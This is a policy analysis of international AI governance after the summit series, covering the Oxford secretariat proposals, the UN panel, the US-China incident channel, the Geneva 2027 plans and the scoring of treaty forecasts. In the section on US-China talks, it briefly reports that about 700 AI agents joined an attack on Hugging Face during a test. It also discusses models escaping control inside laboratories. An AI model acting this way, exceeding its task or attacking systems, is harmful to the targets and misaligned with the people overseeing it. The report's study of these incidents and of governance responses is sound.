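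The network's new name is arguably more accurate than the old one, because its members have been doing measurement from the start. A technical label is also easier for Washington to accept. But the new name leaves out the purpose of the measurement. Krasner's account of regimes puts shared beliefs and obligations ahead of procedures, whereas the network has kept its procedures but no longer publicly states the belief behind them. The network partly passes the institutions test, because its members have their own staff and budgets but the network itself has no staff, budget or authority.

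### The Oxford proposals

The summits themselves have even less permanent structure, since each host controls its own event and no standing group chooses the next host. In January 2025, just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a way to change this. The paper's 30 authors included Bengio, Oliver Guest, staff of Google DeepMind, several Chinese scholars and Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

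They thought the series had done well so far. It dealt with the most capable systems, which no other forum did. It met regularly enough that companies in Seoul could promise to report in Paris, and it gave the companies' safety teams more weight with their management. But this depended on hosts who understood frontier AI and could organise a complicated event quickly, and later hosts might not. Other forums were multiplying, and political attention could drift.

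Their central proposal was to split the summit in two. A core group of perhaps 15 countries and the EU would deal with the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies present as observers. The suggested members included the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The host would set the agenda for a wider group, which would discuss how AI could serve the public. This would let the host hold a broader event without crowding out discussion of frontier risk.

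The rest of the plan supported this split. Core countries would bid to host, with the regions taking turns, and would choose the winner two years ahead. The past, present and next hosts would plan together, as in the G20's troika, and a committee of core members would keep a multi-year roadmap. A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next and work with the host's staff. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on promises. The organisers would also keep in regular contact with the UN and the network of institutes.

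The plan had an important gap. The committee would set the agenda for advanced AI, but hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". A host could still leave catastrophic harm out of the declaration, as France did a few weeks later, though under the plan the committee would have been responsible for asking about it.

In July 2026 Velasco and a somewhat different group of colleagues reviewed what had happened. They credited the series with growing participation and with naming hosts as far ahead as 2028. But they found that it still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term influence on policy. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. The six recommendations have fared as follows over the past two years.

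| Recommendation in 2025 | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countries bid to host, regions take turns, choice two years ahead | Partly taken up. The 2028 host was known two years ahead, but countries still volunteer and no core group votes |
| A small lasting team beside the host's staff | Not taken up |
| A core track on advanced AI and a wider track | Not taken up |
| Successive hosts plan together, with a roadmap for several years | Slightly. India co-chaired Paris before hosting, and the Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting |
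| Annual summits with technical meetings between them | Roughly annual until New Delhi, then a gap of sixteen months. No technical meetings of the kind proposed |
| Regular links with the UN and the network of institutes | Little sign of it in the summit texts. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the UN |

The summits also missed the Oxford group's goal of naming the next three hosts within six months. France named only India in February 2025, and the news that the Emirates would host in 2028 became public a year later in New Delhi, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Since Bletchley Park the hosts have alternated between Europe and Asia, and no country in Africa or the Americas has hosted.

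The hosts' habits have not changed much either. The Swiss government chose two priorities for Geneva, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, and appointed its own delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, to run the summit. Switzerland did get outside advice early. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) describes an invitation-only roundtable in April and an open call for written submissions, which two Swiss organisations turned into a report for the government. Such advice helps a conscientious host, but it isn't binding, and the next host can skip it.

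### The case for staying informal

The Oxford paper also gives weight to the case against fixed rules and a permanent office. Governments joined easily because joining carried no formal obligations. A president who can shape the event around national interests will put time and prestige into it, and other leaders come because a president is asking. Fixed rules could remove these incentives. A permanent office also takes money and long negotiations, and members have to trust whoever runs it. The OECD, for example, has the expertise, but China is not a member. A small informal arrangement lets governments find out what they need before they pay for a permanent office.

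The G7 is a good precedent, since its members have met for half a century without a permanent secretariat, using a small administrative team that changes with each presidency. The Oxford paper also notes that the AI summits developed in an unusual order. In climate diplomacy, a treaty created a secretariat, which then organised the conferences. The AI summits came first, so any secretariat would have to grow out of them, and pushing for one too early could drive away the countries that matter most.

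Bengio, who signed both Oxford papers, told Transformer shortly before the New Delhi summit that he expected it to produce no treaties. He added that "international coordination can be informal" and that such events helped it along. Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he thought countries would eventually want an agreement out of self-interest, since each would like the others to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons.

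American policy strengthens this argument. After Michael Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, it is hard to imagine the United States joining a body with a budget, membership rules and a committee to set the agenda. An informal series of summits may be the only format that can currently include both the United States and China.

But informality has not reliably kept Washington on board. The safety report has no authority over anyone and gives no advice, and the United States dropped out of that as well. The comparison with the G7 also makes the AI summits look better than they are. The G7 has a small, nearly fixed membership of allies who broadly agree on what the meetings are for, while the AI series changes its guest list, name and subject every time. Flexible hosting has preserved the meetings and their attendance but not their subject, and the Oxford paper called for a secretariat mainly so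 that the subject would survive a change of host.

A secretariat alone would not have solved this. Even the Oxford paper described lasting political will as the hardest thing to secure, whatever the design. French officials who wanted a summit about investment would have held one even if a secretariat had existed. But a small office could have kept a list of promises, asked each company and government what became of them, and given the answers to the next host. Volunteers did that work for the Seoul commitments after the Paris deadline, though no government had to respond. Their tracker rated six companies as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

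A secretariat need not be large. The 2026 safety report lists fourteen people in its own, nine at the British institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research centre in Montreal. They handle dozens of writers, nominees from 29 countries and a review by companies and campaigners. But the summits' legacy is fragile because the British institute, which houses most of this secretariat, now also coordinates the network. The report and the network have so far survived a change of government in London and the loss of American enthusiasm. If a future British government cut the institute's budget, both would need a new host, and no international body has a duty to take them on.

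## Cooperation outside the summits in 2026, and the plans for Geneva

In the second half of 2026, governments did more about frontier risk in other meetings than they had done at the New Delhi summit. The United Nations opened a yearly conference on governing AI in July. In September the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Meanwhile, the Swiss government was preparing the next summit, and members of parliament from every party group were pressing it to put extreme risks first.

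### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent their countries. They summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, has been under much the same restriction since the Bletchley summit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss the panel's findings and compare national policies. Its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027.

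The secretary-general proposes the panel's members, and the General Assembly, in which every country has one vote, appoints them. No country may have more than two members. The current members include two Americans, two Chinese and Bengio. This gives the panel a better claim to represent the world than a report whose secretariat is mostly based in a British government institute. But the United States can have no more seats than a country with no AI industry. The panel also covers AI in general, so frontier risk has to share space with jobs, education and development.

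The United States let the resolution pass and then turned against it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American objection has some force, because most voting countries have no frontier developer and would not bear the cost of rules on one, but it is weaker against a panel that is not allowed to recommend rules.

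China has been much warmer towards this kind of forum. In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the Geneva session, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is preparing the 2027 summit, asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments. Such statements commit nobody to anything, and the Dialogue's rules provide for a summary by its co-chairs that governments do not have to endorse.

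The Dialogue still has better continuity than the summit series, because its mandate comes from the General Assembly and does not depend on a volunteer host. However, American hostility weakens participation. Dennis and colleagues had doubted that the United Nations suited negotiations between great powers, and in 2026 those powers did negotiate elsewhere.

### How Washington and Beijing came to talk

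Accidents that summer had made the subject more urgent. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July. Some people in 2023 had expected this kind of incident to prompt governments to act. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier".

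The two governments did not take up the idea of pacing. They had started talking about AI as part of their trade negotiations, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had focused on creating a channel for incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, counts a September session chaired by Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, as the first round of the dialogue, which would explain why both governments later wrote about the "next" one.

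Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described the visit as having ended without a formal AI agreement, although before the leaders met, American officials had announced plans for an incident line. A few hours later, the White House listed the outcomes in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published Beijing's version the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

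| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Warning system | A two-way communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Vocabulary | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |

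President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in wording may be only a matter of taste, but it could still matter in a dispute. Researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and none of the agents that broke into computers in 2026 met that description. If an ordinary commercial model doing routine work for an American company shut down a Chinese port, this would plainly be an AI-related incident under the Chinese wording, but an American official who did not want to report it could say that the model was nowhere near superintelligent.

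On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected American and Chinese officials to share their methods for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he warned that "our interests will not always coincide", and the plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

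Pre-release testing would be the biggest change from 2023, when China stayed out of the Bletchley statement on testing. Bessent expected testing to be on the agenda, but China's public summary did not list it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in the same report, thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that revealed nothing sensitive. For instance, testers could compare how many attempts they allow a model on each task without sharing the tasks themselves, some of which amount to lists of the hardest steps in making a weapon.

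### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. A government might be happy to report the crimes by outsiders on this list but very reluctant to report the accidents by a developer.

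A hypothetical calculation illustrates the reluctance. Suppose that admitting an accident harms a government by 2 units, through embarrassment and what it reveals about its developers, and that the harm would be 50 units if the other side mistook the accident for an attack. If a call would prevent the mistake, the government gains from calling only when it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 4 per cent. That chance is probably lower for an American agent that gets into a Chinese weather archive, and higher for one that gets into a power grid. On this reasoning, governments would use the channel to report accidents that the other side was likely to notice and misread. They would report little about models that escaped control inside their own developers' laboratories, the danger that worried people at Bletchley most.

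A government also has to know about an accident before it can report it. OpenAI took about a week to establish that its agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. During a similar delay, the other government might be deciding how to respond to an intrusion from American computers. Christopher LaRoche, writing about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He thought a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", but said the two countries lacked shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of what to do next.

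As of 17 November, the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel either, according to EconoTimes. This could matter more than the definition. Bessent and He run economic policy, and a finance ministry would not normally decide how to respond to a cyberattack on a power grid. Past lines between the two countries have also failed because officials were unwilling to talk. For example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A working channel needs named officials on duty who have the authority to give factual answers quickly, and neither government has described such an arrangement.

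There is no public sign that either side has used the channel, and it may not be operating yet. As late as November, EconoTimes paraphrased Bessent as saying that the two countries were "establishing" it.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They published no agreement on AI. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as paraphrased in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes noted that it describes no mechanism. The White House had not yet issued its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly after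 the meeting.

Bessent reported the only specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The two positions are compatible, so the agreement may well exist. But the public has only one American official's word for it, much as it had only the British chair's account of the companies' promise on testing at Bletchley.

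Bessent described the understanding's scope in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If software picked 500 targets overnight and a general approved the whole list the next morning, that would satisfy the rule about launching an operation. Whether it would satisfy the rule about "any" decision depends on whether the software made one decision or 500. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

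Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is much broader but less precise, because it isn't limited to a single act that everyone can recognise, such as a nuclear launch. It is probably also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Neither country is known to let software start a major operation alone, so neither would have to change anything now. It would become valuable later if commanders felt pressure to hand decisions to software to keep up.

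Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wanted AI in order to decide faster than its opponents. He thought that without defined limits, wartime commanders could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. An officer who has eight seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Liao supported the presidents' principle and wanted experts to work out in advance concrete scenarios in which AI errors could start or prolong a war.

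Trump took a different line in public on the same day, telling the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That week he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to deals between the two presidents. He told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a regime in Krasner's sense is supposed to keep working under other leaders.

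Trump's Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, so Democrats may soon have more say in policy towards China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expected a more competitive, tit-for-tat relationship after the new Congress convened in January. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, and China threatened countermeasures. Trager and colleagues had wanted chip limits to serve as a penalty for neglecting safety. The United States now uses them to stay ahead, whatever China does about safety, so easing them is not available as a reward for safer behaviour.

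Analysts disagreed about what a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China meant for talks on AI safety. Guo Shan of Hutong Research thought it had made talks less likely, because Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Nicholas Cook, a Hong Kong lawyer who specialises in AI, thought it strengthened the case for dialogue. Chan, who spoke to AFP before the meeting, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve talks, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

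聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of the next round and reported that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round went ahead. There is reason for caution, because Biden and Xi also agreed to talks on AI, two weeks after Bletchley, and their officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

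### Plans for the Geneva summit

The Swiss government has chosen to hold a smaller summit than its predecessors. On 21 and 22 June 2027 it will mainly receive the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state and government, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. This will make it harder to get headlines or a presidential promise, but the most specific passages on severe harm in any summit text so far came from the ministers in Seoul, not from the leaders who had met the day before. Ministers also work on a subject for longer than the two days a president can give it.

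The six-million-franc budget is modest compared with earlier summits, according to the newspaper Blick, which reported Rösti's remarks to an industry forum in Bern. Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further when the United Arab Emirates hosts a year later. "I don't want to promise too much," he said, adding that he did not want to negotiate anything half-finished.

No earlier host had planned a declaration with a second stage. The Oxford researchers had been asking for such coordination since 2025, and the Emirates have a reason to continue the work because they are co-chair in Geneva. If the Geneva text set a June 2028 deadline for governments to agree on a definition of a serious incident, observers could check in Abu Dhabi or Dubai whether they had. If it only repeated that AI should be trustworthy, a second stage would add nothing. The Emirates are a plausible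 partner for the more demanding version. They endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul, and the Emirati company G42 published one of the fuller safety frameworks, though the country's Technology Innovation Institute published none.

Rösti seems to prefer the less demanding version. He told the forum that little besides overly strict guardrails can hold innovation back, and that the state should do only as much as it must. Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2025, but he would leave most other standards to companies. "I just don't want to choke off innovation," he told Blick. He thought strict rules might drive firms away, and that Switzerland's institutions and direct democracy could cushion the risks without overregulation. He welcomed the news that large American AI companies were slowing down, reasoning that a company that caused serious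 damage would also ruin its reputation.

Reputation does restrain companies, but in February it did not stop Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause. Referendums do not help much either, because Swiss voters can decide how Swiss hospitals use a model but not how a company in California trains it. These limits are the reason for an international meeting, and Rösti accepted part of this argument when he said the summit was a chance to build international consensus.

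Members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, jointly asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, provide more resources, and make verifiable results an explicit aim. They argued that being a good host was not enough. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, called the handling of extreme risks especially urgent, and Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party stressed automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

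The Swiss government, the Federal Council, recommended that parliament accept the motion. Andrey wrote in the trade publication Inside IT that the government had hesitated at first, then "developed an appetite", and was now describing the summit more ambitiously at public events. He backs the motion and has an interest in presenting it as a success. A motion instructs the government only if both chambers adopt it. Even then, it would set Switzerland's aims for the summit but could not oblige any guest to sign. As host, though, Switzerland decides the programme, so it could make frontier risk central again.

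Andrey's column has the most concrete proposals for lasting results from Geneva. He wants an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear power and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because manufacturers now largely examine their own models. The Swiss government's laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the international chemical weapons inspectorate, and he would like the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an equally trusted examiner of AI. His other suggestion is a decentralised AI version of CERN, to which Switzerland would contribute its open language model, Apertus, and its supercomputer, Alps.

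His best comparison is with Basel. Central banks set up a committee there in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left banks in other countries unpaid. The committee has a small permanent secretariat and no legal power, and its members put its standards into national law themselves. It agreed on its best-known rule only in 1988, requiring international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. So an informal body with a few staff can produce precise rules that change behaviour. But the central banks had advantages that the AI summits lack. They already supervised the banks concerned, knew what to measure, and came from about a dozen friendly countries, which did not include China.

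### Whether the summits deserve any credit

The doubters have the simpler case. The channel between Washington and Beijing came out of trade talks run by economic officials, after accidents that had nothing to do with the summits. Neither government's account of the September agreement, as reported by Berkowitz and Xinhua, mentions the summits. The human-control pledge follows more directly from the Biden-Xi agreement on nuclear weapons than from the summits. The UN bodies grew out of an advisory group that the secretary-general appointed the week before Bletchley. The United States accepted the bilateral talks while rejecting the kind of multilateral process that the summits were meant to become.

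However, the ideas in Bessent's speech were on the agenda at Bletchley. The United States and China both acknowledged "issues of control" in the Declaration issued there, and the plan for governments to test advanced models before release also dates from that summit. The American testing centre grew out of the safety institute that Gina Raimondo announced there. If American and Chinese experts ever compare methods, the Americans will probably bring lessons from the network's joint exercises. Officials in Beijing and Washington might have learned all this without a summit, but they would have had to start later, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

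The timing supports the doubters' view that the summits did not cause the agreement. China had endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023, but the first official talks lapsed after one meeting, and three summits did not revive them. Governments acted within weeks of a series of public accidents, when a state visit was already scheduled. The summits more likely influenced the agreement's content, and the definition of an incident will be good evidence of whether they did. Officials could base it on the dangerous abilities that ministers listed in Seoul and the tests that safety institutes have developed since. If they instead use the terms of older agreements on cyberattacks and military accidents, it will be hard to argue that the summits contributed much to the channel.

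## Forecasts with numbers or dates, and how they turned out

Most of the hopes people expressed in 2023 are too vague to score, but a few forecasters attached a probability or a date to a specific event. Most of the numbers come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' estimates into a community prediction. This prediction changes as users update their estimates, so each figure holds only for its date. A few other numbers come from a workshop and a betting site that uses play money, and some analysts made dated predictions without numbers.

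| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Probability | Result or latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | May 2023 | 5 or 6, workshop | 15% | Arguably yes, though revoked in January 2025 |
| US limits computing capacity by 2025 | May 2023 | 5 or 6, workshop | 30% after a moderate AI catastrophe, otherwise 10% | No |
| US limits computing capacity before 2026 | December 2024 | 80 | 0.1% | No |
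| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | May 2023 | 5 or 6, workshop | 8.5% | Not known to have happened |
| Chinese president does the same | May 2023 | 5 or 6, workshop | 5% | Not known to have happened |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | May 2023 | 5 or 6, workshop | 50% | Arguably yes, in Seoul |
| Three frontier labs jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026 | Opened May 2023 | 58 | 10% | No |
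| Top institutions at the UK summit make "concrete and meaningful commitments" | Autumn 2023 | 43 | Not available | No |
| UK summit produces no new international regulatory framework | 26 October 2023 | A think tank | None given | Correct |
| Limited progress on global governance beyond voluntary commitments | October 2023 | An annual industry report | None given | Correct, by its own grading |
| UK summit promotes "some" global cooperation | 19 December 2023 | A consultancy | None given | Too vague to fail |
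| Exactly one developer with a published safety policy backs the G7 code of conduct before 2025 | At closing, December 2024 | 15 | 99% | Yes |
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2025 | October 2024 | About 20 | 1% | No |
| Paris summit weakens safety commitments | Before February 2025 | 10 bettors | 56% | Not available |
| Global Partnership on AI is active in 2026 | Not available | 14 | Not available | Yes |
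| US-China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | May 2023 | 5 or 6, workshop | 16% | Open |
| US and China are party to a treaty on AI development by 2030 | October 2024 | About 20 | 20% | 16% in October 2025 |
| US and China sign such a treaty before 2030 | December 2024 | About 20 | 35% | 12% in June 2026 |
| International agency like the IAEA for transformative AI before 2030 | Opened October 2023 | 69 | 50% | 42% to 47% in June 2026 |
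| New safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029 | September 2025 | 34 | 46% | 49% in June 2026 |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% | Open |
| US-China treaty limiting human-level AI before 2030 | June 2026 | 110 | 5% | Open |
| US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | March 2026 | 10 bettors | 6% | Open |
| International moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | March 2026 | 9 bettors | 23% | Open |

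The June 2026 figures predate the attack on Hugging Face in July and the agreement on an incident channel in September, so forecasters may have changed their minds since.

### The workshop of May 2023

Six months before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute and Metaculus held a two-day workshop to find out which American policies would most reduce the risk from AI. Aldred (2023) reported the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part. The organisers gave them four scenarios for 2030. In one, society had agreed to stop at systems slightly better than GPT-4, and in another a single international organisation controlled the only superintelligent system. The participants worked out which developments would lead to each scenario, then estimated how likely each was. On average, five or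 six people answered each question, and the published figure is their median. Aldred warned that the estimates had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little new information could change them.

The participants gave a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring transparency about each other's large training runs. They thought three big laboratories were as likely as not to jointly promise restraint.

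They estimated that a moderate AI catastrophe would raise the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 from 10 to 30 per cent. Several of them expected a "warning shot" to win support for policies that had been politically impossible, much as Guest expected of a risk awareness moment. But they defined a moderate catastrophe very loosely, as any disaster that led one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a convincing fake video of a president could qualify. They put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 80 per cent.

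Within weeks of the accidents of summer 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other. The participants were right that the two governments would cooperate, but the agreement did not limit computing power.

The workshop's clearest miss was on reporting. In October 2023, five months after participants put the chance of a reporting requirement at 15 per cent, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above a certain size to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a strict judge could say that no requirement existed when 2026 began, but most readers would probably say the requirement came about.

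### What a good score is worth

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. An event that happens counts as 1, and one that doesn't happen counts as 0. The score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

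In October 2024, the community prediction that the United States and China would have an AI treaty by the start of 2025 was 1 per cent. They had none, so the prediction's Brier score is (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0001. If the two countries had joined a treaty, the score would have been (0.01 − 1)², or 0.9801.

A score of 0.0001 is nearly perfect, but it took little insight in October 2024 to doubt that the two governments would have a treaty by New Year. The score also cannot show that 1 per cent was a better estimate than 5 per cent. If one treaty came about in twenty such questions, a forecaster who said 1 per cent every time would average 0.0491, slightly worse than the 0.0475 of one who said 5 per cent. Telling two such forecasters apart takes dozens of questions, and there have been very few about AI treaties.

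One disputed result can also greatly change the average score. The workshop put reporting at 15 per cent, computing limits without a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and the two presidents at 8.5 and 5 per cent, and these four deadlines have passed. Assuming the last three came out No, the average score is 0.19 if Biden's order counts as a Yes on reporting, which is only slightly better than guessing. If the order does not count, the average is 0.01, which looks excellent.

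Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. On Metaculus, 11 people estimated a 1 per cent chance of a US-China AI treaty if TikTok was banned or forcibly sold, and a 5 per cent chance if it was not. The ban or sale happened, so the site scored the first estimate and annulled the second, and the 5 per cent estimate cannot be checked. The workshop's 30 per cent and Guest's estimates have a similar problem. The workshop's figure counts only if a moderate catastrophe occurred before 2025, and Guest's estimates assumed a risk awareness moment that observers cannot easily identify.

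### The treaty forecasts over time

Metaculus has two very similar questions about an AI treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* opened in March 2024. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* only requires the two countries to sign. The table shows dated forecasts for 2030 from both, alongside the question on a new safety organisation. A dash means no forecast is available.

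| Date of reading | Party to a treaty by 2030 | Sign a treaty before 2030 | New safety organisation before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | – | – |
| December 2024 | – | 35% | – |
| July 2025 | 19% | – | – |
| September 2025 | – | – | 46% |
| October 2025 | 16% | 26% | 40% |
| June 2026 | – | 12% | 49% |

The June 2026 lists on Metaculus shorten the title to "US-China AI Treaty", but the order of the years and the number of forecasters match the signing question. The figures of 20, 16 and 12 per cent therefore probably come from two different questions and should not be read as one falling series.

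The forecast for the first question fell about as much as the passing of time alone would explain. In October 2024 forecasters put the chance of a treaty over the remaining five and a quarter years at 20 per cent, and so the chance of no treaty at 80 per cent. If the chance of a treaty is the same every year, the chance of no treaty over the four and a quarter years left in October 2025 is 0.8 to the power of 4.25/5.25, or about 83.5 per cent. That leaves a 16.5 per cent chance of a treaty, close to the 16 per cent in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

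The forecast on the signing question fell much faster. The same calculation would have lowered it from 35 per cent in December 2024 to about 26 per cent by June 2026, but it had dropped to 12 per cent. Forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic about the two governments, though there were only 19 of them in January 2025 and 31 in June 2026, so a few newcomers could explain part of the fall. The forecast was this low even though Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treated talks on AI governance and safety as one of that summit's most important results, but forecasters evidently did not expect the talks to lead to a treaty.

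The forecast for a new safety organisation moved the other way. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) asked users whether this forecast would be above 52 per cent a week later. They gave that a 43 per cent chance, and it was not. The forecast was 40 per cent that October and had risen to 49 by June 2026, with 90 forecasters, although less time remained. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* also showed 35 per cent with 86 forecasters, probably between those dates. Users listed American opposition as the main reason for a low number, and an AI disaster that forces governments to cooperate as a reason for a higher one. The question requires only three G7 members, so Britain, Canada and France could bring about a Yes without the United States.

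### How wording decides a result

Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, because a state becomes a party only when it agrees to be bound, usually by ratifying. In 1996 the United States and China both signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it. If they did the same with an AI treaty, the Metaculus question about signing would resolve Yes and the one about being party would resolve No. This explains at least some of the ten-point gap between the two questions in October 2025.

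The word "treaty" also ruled out the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached six weeks before the 2025 deadline, which was the closest the two countries came. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called it the most significant advance to come out of a modest dialogue, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* noted that it "did not amount to a formal agreement". It also concerned the use of AI, whereas the question was about its development. A question about any joint statement on military AI would have resolved Yes.

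A play-money market on Manifold covers commitments from the official US-China dialogue. Under its rules, separate statements by the two governments count if they are identical or nearly identical and come out within 24 hours of each other. The governments published their accounts of the September 2026 agreement on successive days and could not agree on the name of the talks, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

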